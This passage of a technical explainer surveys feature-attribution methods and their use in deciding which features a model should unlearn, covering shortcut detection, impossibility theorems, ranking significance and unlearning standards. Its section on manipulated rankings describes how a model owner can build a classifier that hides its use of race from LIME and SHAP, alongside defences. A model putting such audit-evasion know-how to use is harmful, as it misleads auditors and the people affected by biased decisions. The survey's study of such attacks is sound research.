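ROAR also measures newly trained networks, not the one that produced the ranking. In the earlier example, where a model uses one feature and ignores its exact copy, retraining without the used feature doesn't reduce accuracy, so the correct ranking would fail ROAR's test. Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem and removed several different fractions of the pixels, partly to detect when the last copy is removed. An engineer who wants to know what an existing classifier uses shouldn't rely much on a ROAR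 score.

### Shortcuts planted on purpose

The most direct check is to give a model a known shortcut and see whether its explanations reveal it. Some of the researchers behind the 2018 tests did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). They trained classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added one of three artificial signals to the training images of a single class: a small text tag like a hospital's, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the signal only if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class. For the comparison models, the figure was below 10%.

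The maps did highlight the tag when the researchers knew about it and examined images that contained it. The table gives the average similarity between each method's map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. By the authors' rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Hands: model relies on tag | Hands: model ignores tag | Dogs: model relies on tag | Dogs: model ignores tag |
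|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The columns for models that ignore the tag are the worrying ones, because a map can highlight a tag that has no influence on the prediction. For dogs, the gradient highlighted the tag more when the model ignored it than when the model used it. The blurred background caused the opposite problem, since none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to people who knew what to look for.

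The situation is worse if nobody suspects a shortcut, because an engineer may then look at images that happen not to contain the tag, and the map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of untagged images from a model with the shortcut and a model without it. For images of hands, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three of the methods. They conclude that the maps give no useful warning, but those values indicate only weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps did differ. Still, an engineer usually has one model and no clean version to compare it with, and a difference between two maps of untagged images wouldn't show that a tag was the cause.

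*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing how well all kinds of explanation can detect a shortcut that nobody knows about, and according to its subtitle, some "may be effective". This fits the weak similarities in the earlier study. Explanations may contain information about an unknown shortcut even when a person reading them would miss it.

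Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a classifier with a shortcut, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw explanations but had no warning about shortcuts. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Warning people who saw SmoothGrad explanations didn't change their median answer. The median was below 3 only among people who had been warned and were using TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept named in advance affects a prediction.

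The study supports using rankings to help confirm a suspicion about a visible feature before unlearning it, provided the test images contain the feature and the scores are for the class it favours. Rankings are much less dependable for discovering unsuspected shortcuts, and software that groups saliency maps to find them can also fail.

### Different models with the same score

Better implementation would not fix some of these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to beat guessing when used to infer how a model responds to changes in a feature. The proof applies to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions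 of each feature, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

The problem already appears with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Completeness then forces the score to equal *f*(1) − *f*(0), whatever happens in between or nearby. Here are four models with *f*(0) = 0:

| Model | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output rises steadily, reaching 1 at the input | 1 | Output rises |
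| Output rises to 1 halfway, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
| Output rises to 2 halfway, then falls, reaching 1 at the input | 1 | Output falls |
| Output falls to −1 halfway, then rises, reaching 0 at the input | 0 | Output rises |

A score of 1 doesn't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or do nothing, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. The scores correctly describe the distance from the baseline, but they don't describe how the model behaves near the input.

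The theorem extends this to models with many features under two assumptions. The baseline data must include values outside the neighbourhood in question, which an all-black image or an ordinary training set nearly always does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Under those assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. It follows that for any rule that uses a feature's score to decide whether the model responds to the feature,

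specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule reports a response when there is one, and specificity is the probability that it reports no response when there is none, each taken for the model on which it is lowest. A person who ignored the scores and answered "yes" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem means that no way of using the scores can guarantee better results than this kind of guessing. The paper applies the theorem to whether a model is sensitive to the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray.

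This is a worst-case result, and the models in the proof may be rare in practice, since training doesn't pick networks at random from everything they could represent. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues give a result about averages. For models of the form *f*(*x*) = *a*·*x*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at the input at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three collections of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in nearly all the experiments. Simpler methods that depend only on the model's behaviour near the input did much better on some tables, but no method did much better on images.

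The image results have limited relevance to a hospital marker. The researchers treated single pixels as features and varied them by up to 10% of their range, while one block of the X-ray grid described earlier contains 1,024 pixels, and a marker can disappear entirely. But the theorem extends to groups of features, so it also applies to rankings of blocks.

Several narrower questions still have reliable answers. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. If the question is about a sufficiently small change, the gradient answers it, and the paper proves that a test based on the gradient can then be right every time. For larger changes, one can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs and see what happens. If *ε* is the smallest change in output that matters, *δ* the range over which the feature can move, and *L* a limit on how steep the model can be, then *n* random trials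 never raise a false alarm and have

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five trials are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply with the number of features that can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would need about 20,000 trials at similar settings.

An engineer's question about a marker is usually easier than that because it concerns one specific change. The engineer wants to know whether the prediction would differ if the marker were removed or replaced with one from another hospital, and can find out by running the classifier on each altered image. The marker-swapping experiment on COVID-19 classifiers did this, and swapping a marker is less artificial than leaving a blank corner. A ranking is still useful for deciding which changes to try.

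### Disagreement over the top features

If different methods can be misleading in different ways, it might seem sensible to run several and see whether they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* took this up after consulting practitioners about what they regard as disagreement. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) turns their answers into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

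feature agreement = |top_k(E₁) ∩ top_k(E₂)| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both. Suppose that, for one X-ray, SHAP's top three features are marker (+), lung (+) and collarbone (−), while another method's are lung (+), marker (−) and heart (+). Feature agreement is ⅔, because both lists include the marker and the lung. Rank agreement is 0, because those two have swapped places. Sign agreement is ⅓, because only the lung has the same sign in both lists.

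How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. An engineer looking for features to investigate would check the marker in either case, so the swapped positions are harmless. The opposite signs are more serious, because they imply that the marker raises the estimate of pneumonia under one method and lowers it under the other. If one list had omitted the marker, feature agreement could still have been ⅔, but an engineer using that list would have overlooked the feature that mattered.

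Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as the two kinds of Shapley value do. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that they are right, since they can share a flaw. For example, guided backpropagation agrees closely with an edge detector. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making consensus between explanation methods part of a model's training objective. That could make explanations less confusing, but it wouldn't establish that the consensus is correct, so an engineer would still need to test the model by changing the feature.

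### Rankings that someone has manipulated

So far the errors have been accidental. A model's owner can also cause them on purpose, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME, like KernelSHAP, explains a prediction by running the model on many altered versions of the input. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results and uses its coefficients as scores. Many of the altered inputs are combinations of values that no real person would have. The attack trains a detector to recognise them and builds a model with two parts:

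g(x) = biased(x) if x looks like real data, and harmless(x) if it doesn't

The biased part might use race to decide about every real applicant, while the harmless part uses an irrelevant feature. Since LIME and SHAP mostly test the model on unrealistic inputs, their rankings mainly describe the harmless part. One test used COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States, and counted how often each feature ranked in the top three.

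This matters for unlearning because a company required to remove race from a model could leave it in, hide it from the ranking, and present the ranking as proof of compliance. The attack relies on the same impossible inputs that critics of interventional scores object to. An auditor can reduce the risk by testing the model only on realistic inputs, such as real records that differ in one respect. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence meant to make the attack fail, though attackers will probably adapt to any fixed method of explanation.

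An outsider who can't alter the model may still be able to alter its input. In an explanation-preserving attack, someone changes a few words to make the model err while keeping those words' scores low, so a person reading the ranking would blame the wrong words. Wang and Jia designed their scoring method partly to prevent this. It applies to systems that vote over many randomly masked copies of a text. If an attacker changes only a few words, the method guarantees that the features it ranks as important include altered words, within limits that depend on the size of the change.

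Voting makes such a guarantee possible. A copy in which all the altered words are masked is identical to a copy of the original text, so its vote can't change. To overturn the result, the attacker has to win votes from copies in which at least one altered word is visible. Those votes raise the scores of the altered words, because a word's score depends on how often copies containing it get the winning label. The larger the attacker's winning margin, the harder it is to keep those scores low. The guarantee applies only to models that use voting and only to tampering with a single text, so it doesn't protect against a developer who has trained the underlying model to hide a feature.

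Gradients have a similar weakness, since a change to the input too small to see can alter them drastically without changing the prediction. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker, 2025) measures this as fragility, the largest change in the gradient within a small distance of the input. A fragility of zero would mean the model is linear there. Even small convolutional networks typically have extremely high fragility. A low gradient for the marker on one X-ray may therefore reveal little about the marker's gradient on an almost identical X-ray.

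Their remedy applies during training. Someone first marks the irrelevant part of each image, and the training then penalises the largest gradient that this part could have anywhere in the neighbourhood of the image, not just at the image itself. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical, so they approximate it by taking random samples, searching for the worst case, or calculating an upper limit. The upper limit gives the strongest assurance but becomes too loose to be useful on large networks. Models trained this way made about 20% fewer errors on test data than those trained with the best earlier methods, and the approach worked with only a fifth of the training images marked. It makes a model's low score for a known shortcut more trustworthy, but it can't find the shortcut.

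### Chance in the order

A ranking can change from one run to the next even when no one has tampered with it. SHAP and LIME rely on random samples, so repeating the calculation on the same image and model may put a different feature first. Rankings for a whole dataset can also change, because the scores depend on which examples are in the test set.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, adapted a statistical test to this problem. (This is Giles Hooker, who also criticised permutation importance, not Sara Hooker of ROAR.) The test compares the top feature with every other feature, allowing for the possibility that it came first partly by luck. If the top feature wins every comparison at the chosen error rate, the test certifies its rank. The engineer then repeats the test for second place, third place and so on until a feature fails. The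 ranks certified before then are all correct with at least the chosen probability, such as 95%. Another version certifies which features belong in the top *K*, but not their order.

The guarantee assumes that the estimated scores are unbiased, independent of each other and roughly normally distributed, with known variances. KernelSHAP's scores aren't quite independent, since they are all computed from the same samples. Even so, the test's error rate never exceeded the chosen limit in experiments on neural networks for five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs from each dataset and 50 repetitions per input.

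For ordinary SHAP rankings on a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, the test could certify a median of only one rank at a 5% error rate. For more than a quarter of the applicants, it couldn't certify even the top feature. An engineer who unlearned the top five features for such an applicant might choose a different five after running SHAP again.

More samples can fix this, but an engineer can't simply continue until the test succeeds, because repeated testing gives chance more opportunities to produce a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two procedures that allow for it. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid whenever one stops. StableSHAP discards the samples for a pair of features that it can't separate and draws a new set, whose size it estimates from

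n = (z / (φ_i − φ_j))² · (σ_i² + σ_j²)

where *φ*_i and *φ*_j are the two scores, *σ*_i² and *σ*_j² are the variances of the individual samples, and *z* is 1.645 for a 10% error rate. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.25 and both variances are 0.25, each feature needs about 540 samples. If the gap is half as large, each needs about 2,160. StableSHAP therefore spends most of its effort on close contests. On one input from a dataset about income, it needed only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which was far ahead of everything else.

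Verifying the order of the most important features is harder than verifying which features they are. At a 10% error rate, SPRT-SHAP could verify which five features ranked highest, but it couldn't verify their order on any of the five datasets within its budget. Knowing the top five is often enough for unlearning, since an engineer who plans to investigate all of them doesn't need their order.

However, the certificate means only that the ranking matches the one that unlimited sampling would give for the same score, model and data. If the score is an interventional Shapley value, more samples will make the estimate more precise, but they won't make impossible inputs realistic or remove the ambiguity that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. A fooled version of SHAP could also receive a certificate, because the deception affects every sample in the same way. The certificate also doesn't apply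 to a retrained network.

Some methods, such as integrated gradients with a fixed baseline and guided backpropagation, need no certificate because they involve no sampling and give the same ranking every time on the same network. In the 2018 experiments, guided backpropagation also gave nearly the same ranking after the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers.

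## Why a high rank is not by itself a reason to remove a feature

An accurate ranking shows which features a model uses, and those features may be the correct ones to use. In a good pneumonia classifier, the top feature should be lung opacity, the cloudy patches that radiologists look for. Removing that feature would make the classifier much less accurate.

A low rank doesn't make a feature harmless either. Suppose 30 of 1,000 X-rays come from a small clinic whose marker adds 10 points to the pneumonia score, enough to decide the diagnosis in all 30 cases. Lung opacity adds or subtracts 2 points on every image. The mean absolute contribution is 2 for opacity and 0.3 for the marker, and the marker ranks no higher by median rank. An engineer who looked only at the top of either ranking would miss the marker.

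To decide which highly ranked features to remove, an engineer can ask people to judge them, check them against a list of forbidden features, compare the model with a reference model, compare the forget set with the retain set, or measure what the model loses when a feature is removed.

### Asking people about the top features

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, tried human judgement on a large scale. They used a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because the units of such networks often respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each class of photograph, they ranked the 2,048 units of the second-to-last layer by

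importance of unit j for class i = (mean activation of j on images predicted as i) × (weight from j to i)

This is the unit's average contribution to the score for that class. The researchers took the top five units for each of 232 classes, giving 1,160 unit-class pairs. Five paid workers judged each pair using a description of the class and the five images that activated the unit most, shown with heatmaps and versions that exaggerated the pattern. The researchers called a feature "core" if most workers placed the pattern on the main object, and "spurious" if most placed it on a separate object or in the background.

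The workers judged 1,000 of the features core and 160 spurious. By their standard, an engineer who removed one of the top five at random would have been wrong about 86% of the time. No cut-off in the ranking separated the two kinds. Each of the five ranks had at least 19 spurious features, with more at ranks four and five, so a longer list would probably have included others. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious.

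*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted 4,370 core and 630 spurious class-feature pairs. One unit, which probably responded to mountains, was spurious for marmots, skis and Alpine ibexes but core for volcanoes and valleys. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the label, and an engineer who made the model unlearn mountains for every class to correct how it classifies marmots would make it worse at recognizing volcanoes.

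The workers' labels did expose problems. A standard network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. When Singla and Feizi added noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, accuracy fell by at least 41.5%. Noise on the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%.

The labels also depended on how the question was worded. In an early trial, the researchers defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog with hidden limbs is still a dog. The final definition treats a feature as spurious if it isn't part of the object, which avoids this problem but excludes useful context. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame isn't part of a matchstick but is good evidence of one when its glare hides the stick. The method may also fail for features with no location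 in the image, such as gender or race, which are among those that people most want to remove. Workers without medical training would struggle to judge shadows on a lung. People can review the internal features of language models in a similar way, but their judgments also depend on what they see and how the question is worded.

### Features that decide only a few cases

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case similar to the small clinic's marker, in which ImageNet classifiers associate bird feeders with hummingbirds. A feeder is visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, but none of the five units with the highest average importance in *Salient ImageNet* captured it.

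Neuhaus and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the combinations of units whose contributions vary most among the images of a class, instead of those with the highest average. Suppose a feeder adds 10 points to the hummingbird score in 15% of the images and nothing in the rest, while the bird's beak adds 3 points in every image. The feeder's contribution has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.6, and the beak's has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0. Ranking by standard deviation instead of mean would therefore put the feeder above the beak.

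They also set a stricter standard for removal, under which a feature counts as harmful only if it can trigger the label without the object. To test this, they collected real photographs of features without the object. Several classifiers labelled feeders with no hummingbirds as hummingbirds. Some did so even when bees were sitting on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This standard suits unlearning better than asking whether a feature is part of the object, because it lets the model keep context that only supports a correct answer.

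The search still required some manual work. One researcher labelled components for all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and after a second person checked the results, 322 harmful features remained in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set from 100 of these classes, and *Salient ImageNet* had reported no spurious feature for 46 of them. This comparison favours the newer method because the test set contains only features which that method found.

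### Lists drawn up in advance

If a law or policy forbids using a feature, such as race in lending, nobody needs a ranking to decide to remove it. The ranking only helps show whether the model uses it. But a list of forbidden features can't include a shortcut nobody has thought of.

For images, the list can be a region. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, treat everything outside a box around the object as suspect. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, 196 in their case. They delete one patch at a time, record how far the model's confidence falls, and compute two ratios:

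average index = (mean influence outside the box) / (mean influence inside it)

maximum index = (largest influence outside the box) / (largest influence inside it)

A value above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. Suppose the box around the object holds 100 patches with a mean influence of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.02. Of the 96 patches outside the box, one contains a watermark with an influence of 0.06 and the others have no influence. The average index is about 0.3, which looks safe, but the maximum index is 3. Both indices require someone to draw the boxes, and neither would detect a watermark printed across the object.

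*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) uses a language model to separate a class's core attributes from the rest, then flags as spurious any non-core attribute with more weight in the prediction than the weakest core attribute. If the core attributes of a bird have weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the method flags "branch" at 0.5 but not "sky" at 0.1. This threshold is fragile because one core attribute with almost no weight would bring it close to zero, and almost every non-core attribute would then count as spurious.

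Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, developed a method that needs no human labellers. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 objects or background elements that often accompany a target, and an object detector sorts images of the target by how clearly each cue appears. The score for a cue is

gap = accuracy on images with the cue − accuracy on images without it

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, both take images and text. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they recognised objects more often when certain cues were present. For the cue with the largest difference in each class, GPT-4o-mini recognised the target in 88.0% of images with the cue and 67.6% of those without, and Qwen3.5 in 96.9% and 86.4%. Picking the largest of many differences inflates these averages somewhat. Such a difference is also weaker evidence than an experiment on a single image, because a fire hydrant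 in a warehouse may be harder to recognise for reasons other than the missing street.

### Comparing models and sets of images

An engineer who has neither a list nor qualified reviewers can compare the model with one that never had access to the suspected shortcut. A feature that ranks high only in the suspect model is a candidate for removal. Achara and colleagues compare the ranks of regions across three models. However, a clean reference model is hard to find. Neuhaus and colleagues found harmful features in one network, but the same features misled many other networks trained on ImageNet. A second model trained on the same images would therefore probably share the fault, and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. A difference in ranks doesn't prove a fault either, since equally accurate models can rely on different features.

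Another option is to subtract a feature's importance on the retain set from its importance on the forget set. This suits private facts, where the deletion request already defines the forget set, although in text the same words often matter to both sets. It works less well for the hospital marker. If the forget set is hospital A's images and A has far more pneumonia, lung opacity will also matter more there, so it will score high along with the marker. Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis would reduce this problem.

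### Counting the cost of removal

The remaining rule is to remove a feature only if performance on the retain set stays high. This rule keeps lung opacity in the model, but it can also keep a shortcut such as a marker, because removing the marker lowers performance on images from the training hospitals. That drop means little unless the engineer measures it on data from places where the shortcut doesn't work.

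Neuhaus and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they cancelled the positive contributions of the harmful features they had identified in one network. Its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%, which they regard as "rather positive". In classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", the object often wasn't visible in the cropped test image, so the network had been getting the answer right from the surroundings. The network also got better at telling real examples of a class from images of the spurious feature alone, with its score rising from 0.630 to 0.763, where 1 is perfect.

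The rules can produce different results for the same classifier. The table shows their results for lung opacity, the small clinic's marker, and the signs of a portable scanner.

| Rule | Lung opacity | Clinic's marker | Portable scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the top features | Keep | Overlooked, as it ranks too low | Reviewers may disagree |
| List drawn up in advance | Keep | Remove, if the list includes markers | Remove, if the list includes it |
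| Reference model from other hospitals | Keep | Remove | Keep, if the other model also uses it |
| Clinic's images against the rest | Remove by mistake, if the clinic has more pneumonia | Remove | Remove, if the clinic uses more of them |
| Cost on images from the same hospitals | Keep | Remove, as it affects only 3% of images | Keep, if it helps accuracy |

Only the first two rules can supply a reason for removal. The two comparisons find candidates, and the cost warns of damage.

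### Removing a feature because it is influential

In *Unlearning to Protect*, Hasan and Alam (2026) treat a feature's importance as the reason to remove it. They trained a model to detect attacks on internet-connected devices such as cameras, and a smaller copy to run on the devices. To protect privacy, they wanted both models to forget "sensitive" features, which they define as those that "dominate or contribute most to the model's predictions".

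They ran LIME on one test record of an attack. The highest-ranked feature was *state*, the state of the network connection, and the second was *flgs*, a set of flags that also describe the connection. They set all the first-layer weights for *flgs* to zero. The paper doesn't explain why they removed *flgs* and kept *state*, which is the more sensitive of the two by the paper's own definition.

Without *flgs*, accuracy fell from 99.60% to 99.31% in the large model and to 99.35% in the small one. Accuracy is not very informative here, because only 7,570 of the 15 million records were normal traffic, and a program that always answered "attack" would be right 99.95% of the time. The number of errors is more informative. What the paper calls false positives rose from 12,870 to 20,445 in the large model, so the removal did change its behaviour. The drop in accuracy also varied with the model. Another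 large model, trained by a different method on slightly more data, fell from 99.70% to 85.34%.

None of this connects *flgs* to privacy. LIME estimates how much a feature affects attack detection, not whether it reveals something about a person, and connection flags reveal very little. The same dataset contains the sender's and receiver's IP addresses, which can sometimes identify a household, and the receiver's address moved up to second place in the large model's explanation after *flgs* was removed. The GDPR's right to be forgotten, which Hasan and Alam say their method aligns with, concerns personal data regardless of how much a model relies on it.

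The dataset also includes *flgs_number*, a numerical code for the same flags. If the model took that column as an input, it could still use the information in *flgs* after the weights for *flgs* were removed.

Importance could matter to privacy because, if a model's output depends heavily on a private feature, someone who sees the output may be able to guess the feature's value. But the engineer must first establish, without the ranking, that the feature is private. The ranking is then most useful for finding private features that the model barely uses, because removing them hardly affects its performance.

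## What it means for a model to forget a feature

Whether Hasan and Alam's attack detector forgot *flgs* depends on what "forget" means, and there are at least four standards to choose from:

- **Retraining:** the unlearned model is equivalent to one trained from scratch without the feature. Training involves chance, so strictly speaking the two procedures must produce any given model with the same probability.
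- **Insensitivity:** changing the feature alone never changes the output. In symbols, *f*(*a*, *r*) = *f*(*a′*, *r*), where *a* and *a′* are two values of the feature and *r* is the rest of the input.
- **Erasure:** the model's internal activations *h* hold no information about the feature. In symbols, *I*(*h*; *a*) = 0, where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.
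- **No causal influence:** changing the feature in the real world never changes the output, even after the change has affected other inputs. In symbols, *f*(*a*, *r*_a) = *f*(*a′*, *r*_a′), where *r*_a is what the rest of the input would be if the feature had the value *a*.

### One lender, five ways to forget

A small example shows how far apart these standards are. Suppose a lender knows four facts about each applicant, all coded as 0 or 1: low savings (*v*), a home in the suburbs (*s*), a long commute (*c*) and children (*k*). Everyone in the suburbs has a long commute and nobody else does, so *c* always equals *s*. Parents are more likely than other people to move to the suburbs. Savings are unrelated to the other three facts. The lender's model computes risk as *v* + *s*, which fits the training data perfectly, and now it has to forget *s*. Here are five models that could replace it:

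| New model | Retraining | Insensitivity | Erasure | No causal influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* + *c* | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| *v* + *k* | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| *v*, with an unused copy of *s* in the activations | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| *v* + (*s* − *c*), with the difference computed in the first layer | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| *v* and nothing else | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

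Retraining without *s* produces *v* + *c*, because the commute is a perfect substitute. An applicant who moves house gets a different commute and therefore a different score. With *v* + *k*, moving house doesn't change the score, because moving doesn't cause anyone to have children, but the score still provides some information about where the applicant lives. The third model doesn't use *s* to compute the score, but anyone who can read its activations can find *s* in them.

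In the fourth model, *s* − *c* is zero for every real applicant, so neither the activations nor the score reveals the address. The model fails only when someone changes *s* and leaves *c* alone, which creates a suburban resident with no commute. Whether that failure matters depends on how one settles the old dispute about impossible inputs.

No model can pass all four tests here, because the retrained model uses the commute and the commute reveals the address. The lender has to choose the standard that fits its reason for forgetting. If the worry is that someone could extract addresses from the model, the standard is erasure. If a law forbids the lender from penalising people for where they live, even indirectly, the standard is the absence of causal influence. Testing for causal influence requires knowledge of how the inputs affect each other, which none of the methods below use.

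### Problems with the retrained model

Retraining without a feature is easy if the feature is a column in a table. For images, the engineer has to invent a version of each image that lacks the feature.

*Ferrari* (Gu, Ong and colleagues, 2024) tried this with the mouths in photographs of faces. A classifier trained on the original photographs was 95.86% accurate. Accuracy fell to 75.51% when the training photographs had random noise over the mouth, and to 68.37% when they had a black block there. Some of that loss may come from the missing mouth, but the noise and the block also interfere with training, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much of the loss each effect causes. Any unlearning method looks better when it is compared with a poor reference model.

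Guo, Guo and colleagues (2022) had a similar difficulty with the retrained models in *Efficient Attribute Unlearning*. They used Grad-CAM to find the part of each face that mattered most for an attribute such as sex, cut it out, and trained a new network to recognise smiles in what was left. The cut had evidently removed the smile as well, because the new network's accuracy was 50.1%, about chance, whereas the original network scored 79.0%.

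Comparing only outputs can mislead an engineer even when the reference model is good. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* proves that when two models give the same outputs but encode different features, a single training step on their last layers can make the outputs diverge. The paper tested this with a small image network and eight methods for deleting records. After removing 20% of the training data, the researchers froze each network's internal features and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The network retrained without the deleted data reached 90.29% accuracy, while the eight unlearned networks ranged from 75.46% to 89.69%. The internal features of the best unlearned network were about as far from the retrained network's as the original network's were before any unlearning.

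The same paper explains why matching the retrained model can be so hard. In its theoretical example, the training data contain a shortcut that always predicts the label and a second feature that predicts it correctly for most records but wrongly for a small group. The full model learns only the shortcut, while a model retrained without the small group favours the second feature. An unlearning method therefore has to make the full model learn a feature it never used. One common method, which trains the model on random labels for the deleted records, never matches the retrained model. If those records are 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the second feature. Another method, which trains the model to do badly on the deleted records, eventually matches the retrained model but can take nearly as long as retraining.

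These results concern deleted records, but the lender's case has the same structure. The retrained model gives full weight to the commute, which had no weight in the original model. Treating unlearning purely as removal would produce *v* instead of *v* + *c*.

All of this assumes a model that makes predictions. For models that generate new rows of a table, *On the Difficulty of Feature Unlearning in Tabular Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that removing columns is still little studied and proposes a framework for evaluating it.

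### Estimating what retraining would have done

Warnecke and colleagues aim at the retraining standard without retraining. Their simplest update, with its step size τ, moves the model towards corrected examples and away from the originals. A more precise version replaces τ with the inverse of the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move:

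θ_new = θ − H⁻¹ · [ Σ ∇ℓ(z′, θ) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ) ]

The idea comes from influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much one data point affects a fitted model. Take a model with a single parameter, which predicts the same number θ for everyone and has the loss ½(θ − *y*)². Trained on ten values with an average of 5, it learns θ = 5. Suppose one of the values was recorded as 9 but should have been 4. Correcting it changes the gradient on that example from −4 to 1, a difference of 5, and *H* is 10 because each example contributes 1. The update subtracts 5/10, so θ becomes 4.5, which is exactly the average of the corrected values. The update doesn't require tuning a step size, and it uses the other nine values only to compute *H*.

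The answer is exact because this loss is a simple parabola. For logistic regression and similar models, the loss is convex, meaning that it has one valley and no others, and the update is close enough to retraining for a formal guarantee. Warnecke and colleagues add some random noise during training and call the unlearning ε-certified if, for any set *T* of possible models,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(unlearning gives a model in T) / P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε

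With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%. The experiments used a version that permits a small additional difference.

The noise lowers accuracy, and removing more features requires more of it. In tests on spam, malware, income and diabetes data, accuracy with the Hessian update stayed close to that of retraining for up to 60 changed features. Removing whole columns lowered accuracy a lot on the datasets with thousands of columns. The certificate covers only the difference from retraining, so a lender could get one for *v* + *c*.

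To delete a column completely, the method sets all its values to zero, computes the update, and then removes the column's inputs from the model. The last step is important because, in a weighted sum, the gradient for an input's weight is proportional to the input, so it is zero for a column of zeros. If an engineer only continued training a network on the blanked data, those weights could stay the same, and the network would respond again when given a real value.

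Deep networks have many valleys, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the evidence has to come from experiments. For one of these, Warnecke and colleagues trained a small language model on *Alice in Wonderland* after inserting many copies of a sentence that contained a telephone number. They measured memorisation by the number's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the true one)

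The exposure is 10 if the model ranks the true number as the most likely of 1,024 possibilities, and 1 if it ranks the number 512th. Unlearning the number involved replacing its digits with phrases from the book, such as "under the mouse". This corrected the digits both as features and as labels.

Both updates reduced the exposure to practically zero. The update without the Hessian was about a thousand times as fast as retraining, and the one with it was 28 times as fast. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning one more pass of training on the corrected text, left an average exposure between 31 and 57, depending on the length of the number, so an attacker could still have extracted it. Yet fine-tuning preserved the model's accuracy best, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a method has made the model forget.

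### Training the response away

Gu and colleagues sidestep the retrained model and work directly on insensitivity. Their setting is federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without showing each other their data. If one of them wants the model to forget a feature, the others may refuse to help, so the method, called Ferrari, uses only that organisation's data. It defines the model's sensitivity to the feature as

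s = E[ ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖ ]

where δ is random noise added to the feature and nothing else. The double bars stand for the size of a change, so *s* is the average change in the output per unit of change in the feature. The procedure is short:

1. Take an example and make 20 copies of it, each with different noise in the feature.
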